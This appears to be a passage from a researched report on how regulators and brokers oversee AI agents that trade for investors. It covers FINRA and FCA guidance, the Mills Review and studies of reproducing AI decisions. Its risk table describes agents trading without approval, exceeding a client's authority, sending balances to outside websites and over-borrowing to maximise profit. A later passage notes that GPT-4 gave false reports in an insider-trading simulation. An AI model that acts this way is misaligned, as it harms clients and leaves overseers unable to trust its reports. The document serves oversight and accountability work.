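| Risk | What could happen in an investor's account |
|---|---|
| The agent acts without human approval | It sells $6,000 of a fund overnight |
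| It exceeds the user's actual or intended authority | It buys options when the client wanted ordinary shares |
| Its reasoning is hard to trace | Nobody can establish why it chose one small company out of thousands |
| It stores, discloses or misuses sensitive data | It sends the client's balances to an outside website |
| It lacks specialist knowledge | It sells a fund for a tax loss and buys it back ten days later |
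| It pursues a badly designed goal | Told to maximise profit, it borrows as much as it can |
| It has the usual faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts | It buys a share because of an earnings figure that it made up |

The list covers the main ways an agent can fail, but it doesn't rank the risks or estimate how often they occur. FINRA also suggests that firms consider where to have a person oversee an agent. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA, Ruppert reports that brokers are beginning to explore agents that execute trades. He stresses that his observations create no new requirements.

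Existing requirements can still be demanding. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every broker to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), a law firm's interpretation, argues that a firm's supervision and recordkeeping duties change materially once AI can take action as well as generate content. A broker can supervise AI that drafts letters by reading them before they go out, but an autonomous trading agent will have made the trade before anyone reads about it.

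FINRA became more cautious in its next edition, published on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and changing accounts.

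A broker that applied the last suggestion to every agent couldn't offer agentic trading. FINRA's advice seems to be aimed at agents that firms use in their own work, and it is a suggested practice rather than a rule. Even so, it would be odd if millions of customers could give an agent access to the trading system but the broker's own staff could not. The best argument for treating them differently is that a customer's agent risks only that customer's money, while a fault in the firm's agent could affect every account.

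### Britain's perimeter and its senior managers

In Britain, the dispute is about the regulatory perimeter, the set of activities that require the FCA's authorisation. A company falls inside the perimeter if it carries on a listed activity, such as advising on investments, as a business, whatever technology it uses. Mills considers this approach broadly sound but sees a growing gap between who influences customers and who has duties to them.

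The gap also affects competition. An authorised firm that offers targeted support can make a recommendation for a group of similar customers. A company that runs a general chatbot has fewer duties, but its chatbot can tailor a reply to one person's income, debts and plans without authorisation. Firms told Mills that the rules prevent them from matching this.

Mills assessed how well the main British regulatory regimes would work as AI systems do more. The table gives his results for the three roles in which the system does the most.

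| Regime | Human as consultant | Human as approver | Human as observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Pressure begins to emerge | Influence on customers may come from unregulated activities | May no longer capture the companies with most influence |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Becomes harder to draw | Continuous recommendations may resemble regulated advice | May no longer match how decisions happen |
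| Senior managers' accountability | Works well, but may need people to challenge the AI effectively | Oversight becomes harder | Meaningful human control becomes hard to demonstrate |
| Consumer Duty | Works well | Consent and understanding become harder to demonstrate | One-off consent may be insufficient |

The regulatory perimeter, which sets what activities are regulated, becomes difficult to apply even before the system makes any trades, because a company can influence customers' decisions just by making recommendations. The rules on accountability and consumer outcomes still work at higher levels of autonomy, and are hardest to apply at the "Act autonomously" level.

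Mills recommends that the FCA review the use of general-purpose language models outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months of his July 2026 report. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things as they are. The Treasury, which sets the perimeter, can also bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring full authorisation. Over the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to have more direct powers, including under consumer and digital-markets law. The FCA decides whether to adopt his recommendations.

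If the regulatory perimeter were widened so far that developers needed authorisation before their chatbots could discuss a pension, they might program the chatbots to refuse such questions. Many of the people refused could not afford an adviser. If the perimeter were widened too little, those people would be relying on a service with no formal route to compensation. A middle course would be to keep general explanations outside the perimeter and regulate tools that name a product for a particular person or place the order.

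Britain holds named individuals at authorised firms accountable, as well as the firms themselves. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas it covers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of IT or risk, and advises all senior managers to expect to answer for AI in their own part of the business.

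None of the firms that responded to Mills wanted to change this model, but many were unsure how to comply as automation increases. A manager who approved each large trade could show the approvals as evidence. With an autonomous system, the manager instead has to show that the limits were sensible, that tests continued after launch, and that someone would notice if the system exceeded its limits. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps and track how quickly firms move towards autonomous systems.

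The FCA has so far preferred guidance to new rules. FOW (2026) reports that the regulator said in June it would rely on the Consumer Duty, the senior managers' rules and its existing expectations on governance. It has since published examples of good practice in using AI, but the lawyer David Rundle thinks they do little to clarify what it expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

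### When a firm can't reconstruct a decision

A duty is hard to enforce if nobody can establish what happened. The client with the house deposit has to show that the system had information about it, or should have had it, and the firm has to show what it did with that information. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk argues that firms moving from recommending to acting will need "auditable suitability logic", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*.

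Han turns this need for evidence into a definition, which he calls the Verifiability Gap:

gap = the larger of zero and (verification required − verification available)

How fully a firm must account for a decision depends on the system's authority, who is asking, and what standard of proof they apply, so a regulator may need more than a client does. What the firm can provide depends on whether it can explain the decision from the information the system actually used, and whether it can run the process again. Any gap between the two applies to a single decision and doesn't depend on whether that decision was right, so a firm may be unable to account for even an excellent trade.

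Han demonstrated the problem using real credit applications and a simple statistical model with no language model or randomness. He trained one version on 5,808 records and a refreshed version on 7,745, keeping the same code and thresholds. Each version gave applicants a risk score. It approved those who scored below 0.45, referred those from 0.45 up to 0.55 to a person, and refused those at 0.55 or above.

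The old and new models were almost equally good at ranking risky applicants above safe ones on 1,937 applications that were not used to train either. They gave different decisions on only 23. One applicant's score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which was below the threshold for refusal, so the new model referred the case to a person where the old one had refused the loan. A bank that had kept only the new model could not reproduce the refusal, and any explanation based on that model would be for a different decision.

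The bank could reproduce the refusal by keeping the old model. When Han ran that version again, it returned the same score and refusal every time. He could also change one fact about the applicant at a time and confirm that the stated reasons were the real ones. This model is easy to keep because it is a small file.

The same thing can happen with a rebalancing rule. The example client's program sells shares when they pass 65% of the account. Suppose the bond fund is still worth $40,000. If the price feed values the share fund at $74,290, shares make up just over 65% of the account and the program sells about $5,700 of them. If the feed values the share fund at $74,280, the program does nothing. Because a $10 difference can determine whether the program trades, a firm that later looks up a slightly different price could wrongly conclude that the program had malfunctioned.

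Language models are harder to preserve because the firm usually rents them. Han put 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first. The third and fourth each agreed with the first on only about 29 of the 32 cases, and they didn't differ from it on the same ones. Every change was towards caution, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The newer decisions may have been better, but a firm couldn't use them to explain why the older model had bought.

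Keeping the version fixed doesn't guarantee an identical answer either. In Han's 960 runs of one fixed model, the decision differed once, when the model referred a loan application that it otherwise approved. That rate is very low, but a firm defending one disputed trade can't rule out that the trade was an exception.

A successful rerun can also be misleading. In another test, a small model gave identical answers every time because it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused. An agent that bought the same fund for every client would be a bad adviser, but it would pass a reproducibility test just as easily.

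### What a broker would have to keep

Han recommends that firms keep the model where they can, along with its settings, the exact data its tools returned, any messages between agents, and the thresholds in force. FINRA also suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. The full set of records for a customer's trade would look roughly like this.

| Record | What it could establish | Who probably has it if the agent is an outside one |
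|---|---|---|
| The customer's instruction, the conversation and anything the agent remembered | Whether the agent misread the customer | The customer and the AI company |
| The limits and permissions, with every change to them | Whether the agent had authority to trade | The broker |
| The model's version and settings | Whether an update changed its behaviour | The AI company |
| Prices, account data and web pages that the agent read, with times | Whether it used stale, false or malicious information | The broker for its own data, the AI company for the rest |
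| Requests to the broker's tools, with previews and warnings | Whether the agent ignored a warning | The broker |
| The approval screen as the customer saw it, and the time spent on it | Whether the customer had a fair chance to refuse | The broker |
| The order, the pre-trade checks, the executions and any cancellations | What happened in the market | The broker |

When a customer uses an outside agent, no single company has all the records. Robinhood can show that an agent ordered $8,000 of a stock, but the customer's instruction to buy $4,000 may exist only in their chat history. If the customer has deleted that history, the broker's log will still be complete and accurate, but it will show only a valid order from an authorised agent. Han points out that one missing record at a handover between firms can make it impossible to reconstruct the whole decision.

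A broker could narrow this gap by requiring every agent to attach the customer's instruction, the model's version and a short reason to each order. The instruction and version would be useful evidence if the AI company's software, rather than the model, filled them in. The reason would be less reliable, since GPT-4 gave false reports in the insider-trading simulation. Investigators would have to compare the stated reason with the record of what the agent had read.

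Keeping all this puts customers' privacy at risk, because a stored conversation may describe a customer's debts, illness or divorce, and a thief could steal it. Saved web pages and model responses also take up space, and an agent that checks prices every minute produces a great many of them. A broker could reasonably keep full records of each trade and each refused order, and only brief records of checks that led to no order. The brief records are still needed to investigate cases like Betterment's, in which the harm came from trades that the program failed to make.
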